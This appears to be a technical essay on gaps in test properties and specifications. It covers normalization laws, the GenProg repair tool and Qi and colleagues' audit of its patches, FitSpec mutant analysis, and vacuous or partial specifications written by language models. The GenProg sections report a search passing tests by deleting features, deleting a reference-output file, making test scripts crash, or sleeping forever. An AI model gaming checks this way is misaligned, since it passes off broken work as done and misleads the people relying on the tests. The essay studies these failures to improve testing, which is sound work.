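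This works only because the specification leaves the decoder open. Wlaschin's own tests use a fixed decoder, which writes out each character as often as its count, and only one encoder satisfies the specification with that decoder. The first run must use the first character of the text, because the decoder writes that character first. If its count were too large, the decoder would write the character where the text has a different one. If the count were too small, the next run would have to begin with the same character, but neighbouring runs must differ. The same argument applies to each later run. The trusted decoder is an anchor, since it checks the encoded form against something outside the two programs under test.

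Another of Wlaschin's examples has a similar gap. To test a function that splits text at its commas, he joins the pieces with commas and compares the result with the original. Even with trusted joining code, a function that never splits anything passes. It returns a,b,c as a single piece, and joining one piece gives the original text. Requiring that no piece contain a comma excludes this function, much as requiring maximal runs excludes the runs of length 1. The empty text is then the only input with two valid answers, either no pieces or one empty piece.

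### Putting things into a standard form

Normalization turns different versions of the same thing into one standard form, such as reducing 2/4 and 3/6 to 1/2 or making the spelling of a text consistent. The most obvious property to test is idempotence, since normalizing a standard form should not change it. But the identity function and every constant function are also idempotent, as the example with three words showed.

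An idempotence property can also be false. Claessen and Hughes wrote a function that replaces variables in an expression until none of the variables it is meant to replace remain. They stated as an obvious property that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. QuickCheck found counterexamples with circular replacements. If x is replaced by an expression that contains x, the function never finishes. They had to restrict the property to non-circular replacements, and found that writing the specification correctly took perhaps more work than writing the program.

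Two other properties do better. Here x ~ y means that x and y are versions of the same thing, and n is the normalizing function.

1. The output is equivalent to the input: n(x) ~ x.
2. Equivalent inputs have equal outputs: if x ~ y, then n(x) = n(y).

The first property excludes constant functions if there are two inputs that are not equivalent, because a constant output can't be equivalent to both. The second excludes the identity function if there are two different inputs that are equivalent. Together they imply idempotence, because n(x) is equivalent to x by the first property, so n gives both the same output by the second, and n(n(x)) = n(x).

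Equivalent inputs form groups, and a function satisfies both properties exactly when it sends every member of a group to one chosen member of that group. The number of such functions is therefore the product of the group sizes. For the three words in the spelling example, this is 2 × 1 = 2, which matches the earlier table.

For fractions the choice is much wider. A program could reduce each fraction to lowest terms and then multiply top and bottom by 7, so that 2/4 and 3/6 both become 7/14. This satisfies both properties. Many users would accept it in a program that only needs to detect equal fractions, but not on a printed page. Only the usual form remains if the top and bottom must have no common factor and the bottom must be positive.

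The tester also needs a way to check equivalence and a supply of equivalent inputs. For fractions, a/b and c/d are equal when a × d = b × c, and multiplying top and bottom by a random nonzero number gives an equivalent fraction. Two fractions drawn independently would seldom be equivalent, so the second property would usually pass without testing anything. When normalizing the spelling or wording of a text, deciding whether two versions mean the same thing can be harder than the normalization itself. A tester who therefore drops the first property and keeps only the second has an invariance relation, which every constant function satisfies.

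## 2009 to 2018: search algorithms that repaired programs by removing what they did

In 2014, Wlaschin introduced a teaching device, the developer who writes the worst code that passes. By then, a tool had been producing such code for several years. GenProg, which Westley Weimer and three colleagues presented in 2009, repairs bugs in C programs by trying many altered versions of the faulty program and stopping at the first one that passes every test. It uses no information about the task except the faulty code and the tests. The competent programmer hypothesis therefore applies to the faulty program but not to the repaired one.

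### How GenProg searches for a repair

The user supplies the faulty program and some tests. The negative test fails because of the bug. The positive tests already pass, and they represent the behaviour that a repair must keep. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, describe the search as it worked in 2012:

1. *Choosing where to edit.* GenProg records which statements of the program each test runs. It edits only statements that the negative test runs, and concentrates on those that no positive test runs.

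2. *Editing.* GenProg keeps a population of 40 altered programs, called variants. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another. The three kinds are equally likely. The other statement comes from a random place in the same program, so GenProg never writes new code. Le Goues and colleagues reason that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another.

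3. *Scoring.* A variant's fitness is 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed). A variant that does not compile scores 0.

4. *Selecting and combining.* GenProg fills half of the next population with existing variants. Those with higher scores have a better chance, much as a high reward makes an output more frequent in the later policy-gradient training of language models. Pairs of selected variants then exchange some of their edits to produce the other half, and a new round of editing begins.

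5. *Minimizing.* The search ends when a variant passes all the tests, or after ten rounds. A successful variant usually contains at least ten times as many changes as it needs. GenProg discards changes until dropping any more would make a test fail. It would therefore also discard a useful change that affects only untested behaviour.

The scoring rule can favour a useless program over a working one. Nullhttpd is a small web server that attackers could take over with a POST request, the kind a browser sends to submit a form. Le Goues and colleagues consider a variant that ignores all requests. If the negative test only checks that the server is still running after the attack, this variant passes and scores 10. The original server passes, say, five positive tests and fails the negative one, so it scores 5. The useless variant cannot be the final repair because it fails any positive test that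 requests a page, but a repair could still remove features that no positive test uses.

In the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recalled first trying GenProg on this server with his colleagues. They had five tests, such as requesting a page, and GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair. In the 2012 experiment, the positive tests included POST requests, and GenProg's patch passed the submitted data to another function of the server, which already checked its length.

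### The sort that returned an empty list

In the same talk, Weimer gave one slide to an often-told story about GenProg. MIT Lincoln Labs had tried GenProg on a sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair was to "always output the empty set". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that the faulty program sometimes failed to sort, and that GenProg bypassed its code so that it always returned an empty list.

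The evidence for this case is thin. Weimer's slide appears to be the earliest account by anyone close to the work. Neither account gives the code, the tests or the date, and the two are not independent, because Weimer co-wrote the 2018 paper. In both versions, another laboratory ran the experiment. However, Lehman and colleagues describe their paper as a fact-checked collection of first-hand accounts, and the story is plausible because a single early return statement can be enough to make a program output an empty list.

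Some variants passed by interfering with the test. In one experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file that held the correct output. One variant deleted the file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that once the file was gone, other variants that were still broken also received perfect scores. In another project, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

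### Checking the reported repairs

Examples like these do not show how common such repairs were. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined those patches and the ones from two related tools, AE and RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's selection with random search.

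Qi and colleagues applied each patch, ran the patched program on the test inputs, and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch plausible if all the outputs matched. They judged whether each plausible patch fixed the bug, and for each one that did not, they wrote or found a test that exposed the mistake. For RSRepair they looked only at the first five patches for each bug. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and ran it on all 105 bugs.

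| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 | – |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | – |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 | – |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | – |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

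A deletion here means removing one statement or block of code, or inserting one return or exit statement that skips the code after it. The patches often looked more complicated, but they had the same effect. Qi and colleagues also concluded that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were not bugs, because the developers had deliberately changed what the program did.

### How wrong patches passed

Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches did not produce correct outputs even on the test inputs. GenProg accepted them because some tests checked only the exit code, not the output. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, by convention 0 for success. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy.

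Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 checked only that the exit code was 0. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, 137 of which gave wrong outputs. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers, not the GenProg team, had written the test scripts.

The developers of PHP, a programming language, had written their test script in PHP. GenProg ran that script with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that tested it. The code that read the result also discarded the part of the status number that records a crash, so a test counted as passed if the patch made the script crash. Of GenProg's 196 PHP patches, 167 were not plausible. Weimer had described this problem in his 2013 talk, in which GenProg "fixed" PHP by making it crash every time.

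All 304 of GenProg's implausible patches were for libtiff and PHP. The other wrong patches passed tests that compared the program's output with the correct output, because those tests did not use the features the patches had damaged. The exit-code checks left the property gap described earlier, and the missing tests left a sampling gap.

Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would lead to better repairs. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on each bug for which it had produced a wrong patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none.

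A search can return only programs that its edits can reach. Let S be the set of functions those programs compute. Any program the tool returns must compute a function in both S and A(P, T), the set of functions that pass the tests. Adding tests shrinks A(P, T), but if S does not contain the intended function, the best possible result is no patch. SPR, a later tool by Long and Rinard, can reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg can reach only 3 of those patches.

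### Kali, which only removes

Kali can only force an if statement to always take the same branch, insert a return statement, or remove a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 statements that seem most closely related to the bug, so it has fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug. The other tools appear to have had tens of thousands. GenProg also needs the developer to specify which file to repair.

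Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and GenProg for 18. The comparison is a little unfair to GenProg, because Kali ran with the corrected test scripts. A GenProg run that stopped when a faulty script accepted a bad patch might otherwise have gone on to find a plausible one. This disadvantage does not explain the small number of correct patches, since the reruns with corrected scripts produced no correct ones.

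Removing code is sometimes the right repair. For two of the three bugs that Kali fixed, the developers' own fix also only deleted an if statement. For the third, forcing one branch had the same effect as the developers' change. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for producing correct patches, but they found that its incorrect patches often pointed to the exact lines that needed changing.

Other deletions could do serious damage. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The check rejected valid data in one test, but no test contained data that it should reject. The patches removed the check, which restored an old vulnerability that let attackers run their own code. A patch for gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

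### Why a search finds deletions first

Suppose GenProg has picked a statement to edit in a program with 1,000 statements. It deletes the statement one time in three, but makes any particular insertion only one time in 3,000, because it also has to pick the right statement to copy. If the deletion and exactly one insertion pass the tests, the deletion is 1,000 times as likely on each try, so a search that stops at the first success will return it about 999 times in 1,000. Several insertions may pass, which makes finding one more likely, but inserting a return statement often amounts to a deletion because the program skips the code after it.

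The fitness score does little to correct this. Most of the 105 bugs came with only one negative test, so the faulty program already passes every test but one. A variant halfway to a correct repair scores no better than the original, so the score can't guide the search towards the repair. Qi and colleagues note that genetic search can then become little more than random search, and that RSRepair reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

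The choice of where to edit can make degenerate repairs more likely. If only the negative test runs a statement, deleting that statement cannot change the result of any positive test, so the deletion only has to make the failure go away. GenProg's 2012 method directs most edits to such statements. This is only part of the explanation, though. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer (2013), in *Current challenges in automatic software repair*, report that GenProg did better on the larger set of bugs when it gave equal weight to all the statements that the negative test ran, or favoured those that the positive tests also ran.

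Deleting a feature is an easy way to pass a test that checks only that something, such as a crash or a false alarm, does not happen. The order check on a sort is a test of this kind, because it checks only that no two neighbouring numbers are the wrong way round. Weimer proposed asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. The table applies a version of his questions to several checks, assuming that none of the three programs prints anything and that the tester eventually stops the one that sleeps.

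| What the test asks | Exits at once | Always crashes | Sleeps for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| the output does not contain a certain error message | passes | passes | passes |
| the numbers in the output are in order | passes | passes | passes |
| the program uses little processor time | passes | passes | passes |
| the program ends within 10 seconds | passes | passes | fails |
| the exit code is 0 | passes | fails | fails |
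| the output equals a stored, non-empty correct output | fails | fails | fails |

A test suite combining the first five checks would still accept the program that exits immediately. A single comparison with a correct output rejects all three programs, but it protects only the features that the test uses.

### The case for deleting code

Before the 2015 study, Le Goues and colleagues had argued that deleting code need not reduce what a program can do. Seven of the 16 GenProg patches in their 2012 article deleted code. Their patch for the directory server OpenLDAP removed a loop that read long message tags. Removing it limited the server to 127 kinds of tag, but OpenLDAP defines only about 30, so no user would notice.

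Their PHP patch is harder to defend. The bug was in the code that replaces a single character throughout a text, and the patch disabled this operation, so that it returned the text unchanged. The patch passed every test, so none of the tests can have depended on the result of such a replacement. Le Goues and colleagues wrote that disabling a function is often a legitimate response to a security problem, as when a system runs in "safe mode", though they accepted that it could do harm in other settings. But an administrator who turns on safe mode knows what is missing, while someone whose PHP program gets its text back unchanged cannot tell whether the replacement is switched off or there was nothing to replace.

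In the 2013 review, Le Goues and colleagues wrote that when GenProg had too few positive tests, it seemed more likely to remove functionality from a program than to create new vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues found both problems, as in the libtiff case.

Weimer said in his talk that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. On this view, a sort that returns an empty list is the fault of whoever wrote the tests. That is fair for the sort and for nullhttpd, where adding tests led to a good repair. It is less convincing for the 105 bugs, because when Qi and colleagues improved the tests, they found that the technique also limited the repairs. They also argued that the same tests can be good enough for human developers, who know what the application is for and want to write correct patches.

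### Overfitting, and choosing among the patches that pass

Researchers call a patch overfitted if it passes the tests used to produce it but fails on other inputs. Smith and others measured the problem in 2015 on IntroClass, a collection of faulty programs that students had written for six small tasks. They added tests that together ran every branch of a correct version of each program. According to *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, by Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, between 40% and 50% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

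Zemín and colleagues asked whether the surviving patches were correct, and whether more tests would reject more of them. They ran four repair tools on IntroClass with the original tests, then with about 100 and about 1,000 more. They checked the resulting patches against formal specifications, using a program that searches for inputs on which a patch violates its specification. Overall, the tools were significantly more likely to accept a wrong patch than to produce a correct one.

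One of the six tasks was to convert a whole number into its digits. With the original tests, one tool produced patches for 4 of 75 faulty programs, none of them correct. Zemín and colleagues then added a test for every whole number from −512 to 511. The tool still produced two patches, both wrong, so they must fail on numbers outside that range.

Other researchers therefore changed how a tool picks among the patches that pass. Prophet, which Long and Rinard built after SPR, learns from a large database what successful human patches tend to look like, and tries the most similar candidates first. This partly restores what the competent programmer hypothesis used to provide, since a patch that merely deletes a feature can pass the tests without looking like something a programmer would write. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with 2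 for GenProg. Long and Rinard also co-wrote that 2015 study, so the figure comes partly from Prophet's own developers.

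## 2016 to 2026: measuring how many wrong programs a set of properties admits

Qi and colleagues found GenProg's wrong patches by examining them one at a time after the search had finished. FitSpec (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) looks for gaps in a set of properties before anyone has written a wrong program. The programmer supplies a correct Haskell function and the properties it should have, and FitSpec searches for other functions that have them too. If there are none, the set of properties is complete. It is minimal if removing any property would admit more functions.

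### Variants of a correct function

FitSpec makes mutants without looking at the function's code. It gives each mutant a short list of exceptions, which are inputs for which the mutant returns a different result from the original function. One mutant of a sorting function turns 0, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 1 and sorts every other list correctly. FitSpec produces mutants in order of size, which is the number of exceptions plus the sizes of the inputs and outputs in them. Every exception changes a result, so no mutant computes the original function. Mutants made by editing code often do compute the original function, and in their 2024 experiments Fu and colleagues had to identify and discard 499 such mutants out of 3,728, partly by hand.

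FitSpec tests every mutant against every property and works out which mutants survive each subset of the properties (32 subsets for five properties). If two subsets leave the same survivors, it reports a conjecture that they are equivalent. If every survivor of one subset also survives another, it reports a conjecture that the first implies the second. It also reports the simplest mutant that survives all the properties, and the smallest subsets that reject the same mutants as the whole set.

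On a small enough problem, the search covers every function. There are 4 functions from truth values to truth values and 16 from pairs of truth values, so a programmer who specifies "not" and "and" together has 63 wrong combinations to exclude. FitSpec tested all 63 against seven properties and found four minimal sets of three properties that exclude them all. One set requires that not(not p) = p, that (p and p) = p, and that (p and not p) is false. If "not" returned its input, the third property would require (p and p) to be false, which contradicts the second. The result amounts to a proof because the 63 are all the wrong combinations, including those that use constant functions or the identity.

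### The sorting run

Sorting has infinitely many wrong versions, so FitSpec can test only some of them. Braquehais and Runciman started with five properties:

- The output is ascending.
- It is as long as the input.
- An item is in the output exactly when it is in the input.
- An item is missing from the output exactly when it is missing from the input.
- The output of a non-empty list starts with its smallest item.

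Of 4,000 mutants, three survived. They turn 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, which has the right length and the right distinct values but the wrong number of copies of each. FitSpec also conjectured, correctly, that the third and fourth properties are equivalent and that the last follows from the first and third. When Braquehais and Runciman required each value to occur as often in the output as in the input, no mutant survived, and the properties about length and membership became redundant. The remaining properties, "ascending" and "same number of each value", are the pair already shown to determine sorting.

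The number of survivors depends on where the run stops. A mutant that turns 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1 satisfies the same five properties and is the same size as the three survivors. It would have been a fourth survivor if the run had reached it.

A tutorial for FitSpec starts from no properties at all and adds one whenever a mutant survives:

| Property added | Mutants tested | Survivors | Smallest survivor |
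|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,000 | 2,000 | turns the empty list into 0 |
| the empty list stays empty | 2,000 | 984 | turns 0 into the empty list |
| a one-item list stays the same | 500 | 134 | turns 0, 0 into the empty list |
| same length | 500 | 12 | turns 0, 0 into 0, 1 |
| same members | 500 | 2 | turns 0, 1 into 1, 0 |

The tutorial run switched from 2,000 to 500 mutants partway, so only the shares of surviving mutants are comparable, and they fall from 49% to 27%, 2% and less than 1%. Yet none of these properties involves order, so a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies them all. The last surviving mutant shows which property is missing, but a tester who looked only at the kill rate of over 99% might have stopped adding properties.

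### Why small changes expose gaps in postconditions

The mutant that turns 0 into the empty list behaves on that one input like a sort that always returns an empty list. If every property in a set is a postcondition and some wrong program satisfies them all, however different from the correct one, then a mutant with a single exception also satisfies them. This mutant returns the wrong program's output on one input where that program is wrong, and the correct output everywhere else. It passes because a postcondition checks each output separately, and FitSpec will find such a mutant if it runs long enough.

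Braquehais and Runciman applied FitSpec to a library for sets. Their first property for deletion required only that the deleted item be absent from the result, so a delete operation that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. The surviving mutant that FitSpec reported was much less extreme. It returned a set containing 1 when 0 was deleted from the empty set. The property did not constrain the other items, so they repaired it by requiring every other item to be present after the deletion exactly when it was present before. The repaired property excludes both programs. They also found a real fault in the library when FitSpec reported that the original function for dividing a set into parts violated its specification.

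### Why they can miss gaps in relations between runs

The argument fails for properties that compare runs, because a mutant that copies a wrong program on one input will usually clash with the correct outputs elsewhere. For example, suppose a sine program is tested only against the property f(x + 2π) = f(x). A mutant that differs from sine on only finitely many inputs is wrong at some x but right at x + 2πn for large n, so two neighbouring outputs in the sequence f(x), f(x + 2π), f(x + 4π), … must differ. The relation therefore kills every such mutant and gets a perfect score, even though every constant function satisfies it.

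FitSpec produced a false verdict of this kind for the law that sorting a list with x in front gives the same result as sorting the rest of the list and then inserting x in its place. None of the 4,000 mutants survived this law alone, so FitSpec reported it as apparently complete. But Braquehais and Runciman noticed that a sort that adds the largest possible number to the end of every result also satisfies the law, as does one that adds a 5 to every list and returns 3, 5, 9 for 9, 3.

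More mutants would not have helped, because each of FitSpec's mutants is wrong on only finitely many lists, while any wrong program that obeys the law must be wrong on infinitely many. Inserting x into two different lists gives two different lists, so if a program that obeys the law is wrong on one list, it is also wrong on that list with any item added to the front, and the same argument applies to each longer list.

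Their heap example contains three such verdicts. A heap is a collection that gives quick access to its smallest item, and the function under test merges two heaps. They started from eight laws that another tool had generated, and no mutant out of 2,000 survived. FitSpec listed three subsets as apparently sufficient by themselves:

- *Associativity.* Merging three heaps gives the same result whichever two the program merges first. Braquehais and Runciman point out that a merge that always returns an empty heap satisfies this law.
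- *The insertion law.* Inserting an item into the second heap before merging is the same as inserting it into the merged heap. They put this verdict down to the code, in which insertion itself uses the original merge. But even if insertion is correct, a merge that throws away the first heap and returns the second obeys the law.
- *Four laws together,* which they recommend as the best refinement. The order of the heaps doesn't matter. Merging with an empty heap changes nothing. A non-empty heap merged with itself keeps the same smallest item. Merging it with a copy that lacks the smallest item is the same as merging it with itself and then removing the smallest item.

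Apart from the order of the heaps, these four laws cover only merging a heap with itself, with an empty heap, or with a copy that lacks its smallest item. A function that handles those cases correctly and returns an empty heap for every other pair satisfies all four. It would lose both items when merging a heap that holds 1 with a heap that holds 2. In this case a longer run would have found the gap, because a mutant needs only two exceptions to expose it, one for each order of the two heaps.

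### Inductive testing

The insertion laws fail to determine sorting and merging because each relates the result for a larger input to the result for a smaller one, and nothing fixes the result for the smallest. Hughes describes how to complete such laws in his tutorial on binary search trees, crediting the idea to Koen Claessen. He calls the method inductive testing, after proof by induction. For the union of two trees, which keeps the first tree's value when both contain a key, two laws are enough:

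union(empty, t) = t  and  union(insert(k, v, s), t) = insert(k, v, union(s, t)).

Suppose the first tree holds the value a under key 1 and b under key 2. Applying the second law twice moves the insertion of 1 and then the insertion of 2 outside the union. This leaves the union of the empty tree with t, which is t by the first law. The result is therefore t with b inserted under 2 and then a under 1. The same steps work for any first tree, so no other function satisfies both laws, if we regard two trees with the same contents as equal.

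This reasoning assumes that insertions can build every tree. Hughes also tests this assumption, using a function that lists the insertions needed to rebuild a given tree. He runs the test on trees produced by deletion and union, because his random trees are all built by insertions and so could never be counterexamples.

The heap's insertion law is the second of these laws with its two arguments swapped. Adding "merging with an empty heap changes nothing" would have completed it, just as "the empty list stays empty" completes the insertion law for sorting. However, the two laws for union determine union only relative to insertion, so if insertion is wrong, union will be wrong in a corresponding way.

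### Eight faults and a library that stores nothing

Each of the eight faults that Hughes planted in his tree code had its own version of the program:

| Operation | Planted fault | Exposed by checking the order of keys? |
|---|---|---|
| insert | discards the old tree and keeps only the new entry | no |
| insert | adds a duplicate if the key is already there | yes |
| insert | leaves the old value if the key is already there | no |
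| delete | returns only what remains of the tree from the deleted key downwards | no |
| delete | compares keys the wrong way round, so it works only at the root | no |
| union | assumes that all keys in the first tree come before those in the second | yes |
| union | assumes this whenever the first tree's root key is the smaller one | yes |
| union | does not always prefer the first tree's value | no |

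His postconditions, metamorphic relations and reference comparisons caught them all, but these are faults in a program that otherwise works. It is easy to work out by hand how the same properties fare against a library in which inserting, deleting and taking a union always return the empty tree:

| Kind of property | Properties | Planted faults missed | Average tests to expose a fault | Properties that the empty library passes |
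|---|---|---|---|---|
| validity (keys in order) | 6 | 5 | – | 6 |
| postconditions | 6 | 0 | 77 | 4 |
| metamorphic relations | 16 | 0 | 56 | 15 |
| comparison with a reference | 5 | 0 | 5.8 | 4 |

Hughes left the duplicate-entry fault out of the averages because it makes the test trees invalid. The count of 16 relations excludes three weaker variants, which apply only when two keys differ. Each variant exposed one fault, while the full versions exposed three or four.

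The empty library does so well partly because Hughes generates random trees with the insert operation under test. If that operation always returns the empty tree, every test tree is empty, and most relations compare one empty tree with another. The library fails only one metamorphic relation, which requires that after an insertion, a search for the inserted key finds the new value and a search for any other key gives the same result as before. The library fails it only when a test happens to pick the same key for the insertion and the search, as about 3.3% of tests do. If Hughes had restricted this relation to different keys too, the empty library would have passed every metamorphic relation.

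The relation that did best on the planted faults was

union(delete(k, s), insert(k, v, t)) = insert(k, v, union(s, t)).

It exposed all eight by itself, and the empty library satisfies it. The four relations that involve the empty tree exposed none of the planted faults. Two of them require the union of any tree with the empty tree, on either side, to equal the original tree, and the empty library would immediately fail both if the test trees came from another source.

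### The fewest relations that catch every mutant

Testers who have dozens of relations may want to keep only a few, since every relation requires extra runs. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a covering problem. It tabulates which relations detect which mutants, and the task is to find the smallest set of relations that together detect every mutant the full collection detects.

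This is the same problem as Set Cover, a standard computer science problem with no known method that is both exact and always fast. A simple method repeatedly picks the relation that detects the most mutants not yet covered. For q mutants, it picks at most 1 + ln q times as many relations as necessary, which is about eight times as many for 1,000 mutants. An exact solver can often handle tables of moderate size.

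Li and colleagues also ask when a tester can save work by sorting mutants into classes and covering one representative of each. This is safe if, for every mutant, some representative is detected only by relations that also detect that mutant. Suppose there is one class and only relation A detects its representative. A tester who keeps only A will also cover a mutant that both A and B detect, but will miss one that only C detects. The number of relations missed this way can be arbitrarily large, even with a single class.

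One relation exposed all eight of Hughes's faults, so the smallest complete set contains only that relation. Adding the empty library as a ninth program raises the minimum to two, because only the relation about searching after an insertion rejects the empty library, and that relation exposed just three of the eight faults.

Li and colleagues don't require the chosen relations to detect mutants that no candidate relation detects, and they report those mutants separately. In their test of OpenBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, five relations detected seven mutants and an eighth went undetected. Excluding the eighth makes sense when choosing among the available relations, since none of them detects it. But a constant function that satisfies every candidate relation would also be excluded, and the chosen set would still count as complete. Li and colleagues claim completeness only relative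 to the mutants they include, each of which contains one change.

### Scores that count relations or mutants

The adequacy measure that Fu and colleagues proposed in 2024, which asks for at least k relations of different forms per input, does not need mutants. Their worked example is a program that returns the sine or the cosine of an angle, as requested. It has five relations:

- Adding 360° to the angle changes nothing.
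- Reversing the sign of the angle reverses the sign of its sine.
- The cosine of an angle between 90° and 270° is at most the sine of any angle between 0° and 180°.
- From 0° to 180° the cosine never rises, and it stays between −1 and 1.
- The squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1.

A program that returns 0 for every sine and −1 for every cosine satisfies all five, so it passes for any k and any number of angles. In the experiments, the gains shrank as k increased, and Fu and colleagues recommend 2 or 3. They measured those gains on mutants with one fault each. The experiments also exposed a real fault in a program that researchers had used in testing studies for over a decade. The program mishandled text that opened with a quotation mark and never closed it.

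Mutants have more influence when a program uses them to choose the relations. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) generates relations with an evolutionary search that penalizes false alarms and missed mutants. For 18 of 23 Java methods, the relations detected more than 20% of the mutants, the paper's threshold for calling the result effective. Researchers have since used similar scores for specifications written by language models.

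For a program that computes kᵉ, one relation the search found is that lowering the exponent by 1 divides the result by k. Like the insertion laws, this relation doesn't cover the smallest case, k⁰ = 1, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it for every k other than 0.

The program in that example starts with a result of 1 and multiplies it repeatedly. A single edit, changing the 1 to 0, makes it a constant function that returns 0 for every input. Mutants made by editing code therefore sometimes include programs that behave very differently from the original and that FitSpec's lists of exceptions cannot produce. Whether they do depends on how the programmer wrote the code.

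### Adding constant, copying and empty programs

A more dependable way to include distant programs is to add them on purpose. FitSpec already accepts mutants written by hand, and when Braquehais and Runciman supplied the sort that adds the largest number, the tool correctly reported that the insertion law alone was incomplete. For future versions they suggest generating mutants that return a constant or one of their arguments. A few such programs per function would expose some of the gaps above but not others:

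| Properties | Result on small changes | Wrong program that passes | Would a constant, copying or empty program expose the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| merge: associativity | no survivors in 2,000 | always returns an empty heap | yes |
| merge: insertion law | no survivors in 2,000 | returns the second heap | yes |
| trees: the relation that caught all eight faults | all faults exposed | every operation returns the empty tree | yes |
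| merge: the four recommended laws | no survivors in 2,000 | returns an empty heap for most pairs | no |
| sort: insertion law | no survivors in 4,000 | adds a 5 to every list | no |

In the fourth case, a merge that always returns an empty heap breaks the law about merging with an empty heap, and one that always returns the same argument, whether the first or the second, breaks the law about order. The wrong program passes because it is correct in the few cases the laws cover. In the last case, the wrong program sorts its input and then spoils the result, so it is neither trivial nor close to the correct function.

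The extra programs need a separate line in the report, because adding three of them to 4,000 mutants changes the kill rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point even if all three survive, though a single survivor proves that the properties are incomplete. The tester also has to replace related operations together. If only the union operation in Hughes's library returned the empty tree, the relation that caught all eight faults would reject the library, because inserting a key into an empty tree gives a tree with one entry. If insertion also returns the empty tree, the same relation accepts the library.

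## 2021 to 2026: specifications written by language models that admit wrong code

FitSpec needs a correct program to compare with, and a programmer has to supply the properties. Language models can do part of both tasks. Researchers have scored models on writing programs from plain-language descriptions since 2021, when the test set HumanEval appeared. They now also ask models to write the specification, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition.

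In program verification, the programmer gives a tool such as Dafny, Lean or Verus (for Rust programs) a program, a precise specification and the steps of a proof. The tool checks that, for every input the precondition allows, the program's output satisfies the postcondition. Like Hoare's proofs, this covers every allowed input instead of a sample, but it establishes only the properties in the specification. If the specification is partial, the tool can accept a valid proof about a wrong program.

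### Valid proofs of wrong programs

A simple example is findMax, Prasetya and colleagues' name for the task of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. If a model writes only the first half of the postcondition, "the result is a member of the list", a program that returns the smallest number provably satisfies it. So does a program that returns the first item, and that proof takes one step, because the first item of a non-empty list is a member of it. For the list 5, 2, 10, the specification allows any of the three numbers.

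If the model instead writes only "no member exceeds the result", the specification allows 20 for the same list. If the language stores integers in 64 bits, even a program that always returns the largest integer that fits will verify. Also requiring the result to be a member of the list leaves only one answer, because two members that are each at least as large as every member must be equal.

A postcondition can also be too strict. For a program that returns the largest number, a model might add that the result must be at least 0. No member of −5, −2, −10 meets this requirement, so no program can be proved correct, and the programmer finds out that something is wrong.

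### Preconditions that no input satisfies

The proof covers only the inputs that the precondition allows. In the case called vacuity, the precondition allows no inputs, so every program passes verification, whatever the postcondition requires.

One wrong character in a specification can make it admit wrong code. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, or returning −1 if k is absent. The precondition requires the item at position i to be at most the item at position j whenever i ≤ j. If someone writes "less than" instead of "at most", every item has to be smaller than itself, because the condition still applies when i = j. Only an empty array satisfies that, but the task guarantees at least one item. A program that always returns −1 would then verify, even with a correct postcondition.

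A specification can also be vacuous for only some inputs. The table is based on four faulty specifications that Agarwal and colleagues give for this task. The last column follows from the definition of verification.

| Fault | Example | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| precondition too strict | requires strictly increasing arrays, which excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | a program may do anything on arrays with repeated numbers |
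| precondition too loose | allows the unsorted array 3, 2, 3 | a correct binary search has no proof |
| postcondition too strict | does not allow −1 | no program has a proof |
| postcondition too loose | allows any position that holds k | a program that returns position 3 for 20 in the array above can verify, though the leftmost is 1 (counting from 0) |

The strict precondition and the loose postcondition are the dangerous faults because the proof still succeeds. The strict precondition also hides the mistake in the last row. In a strictly increasing array, k occurs at most once, so a program that finds any occurrence also finds the leftmost.

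A precondition that rejects every input is correct on all invalid inputs, so only a valid input can reveal the error. Similarly, only a wrong output can reveal that a postcondition accepts everything. Testing a specification therefore requires inputs and outputs that it should accept and others that it should reject.

### The postcondition benchmark

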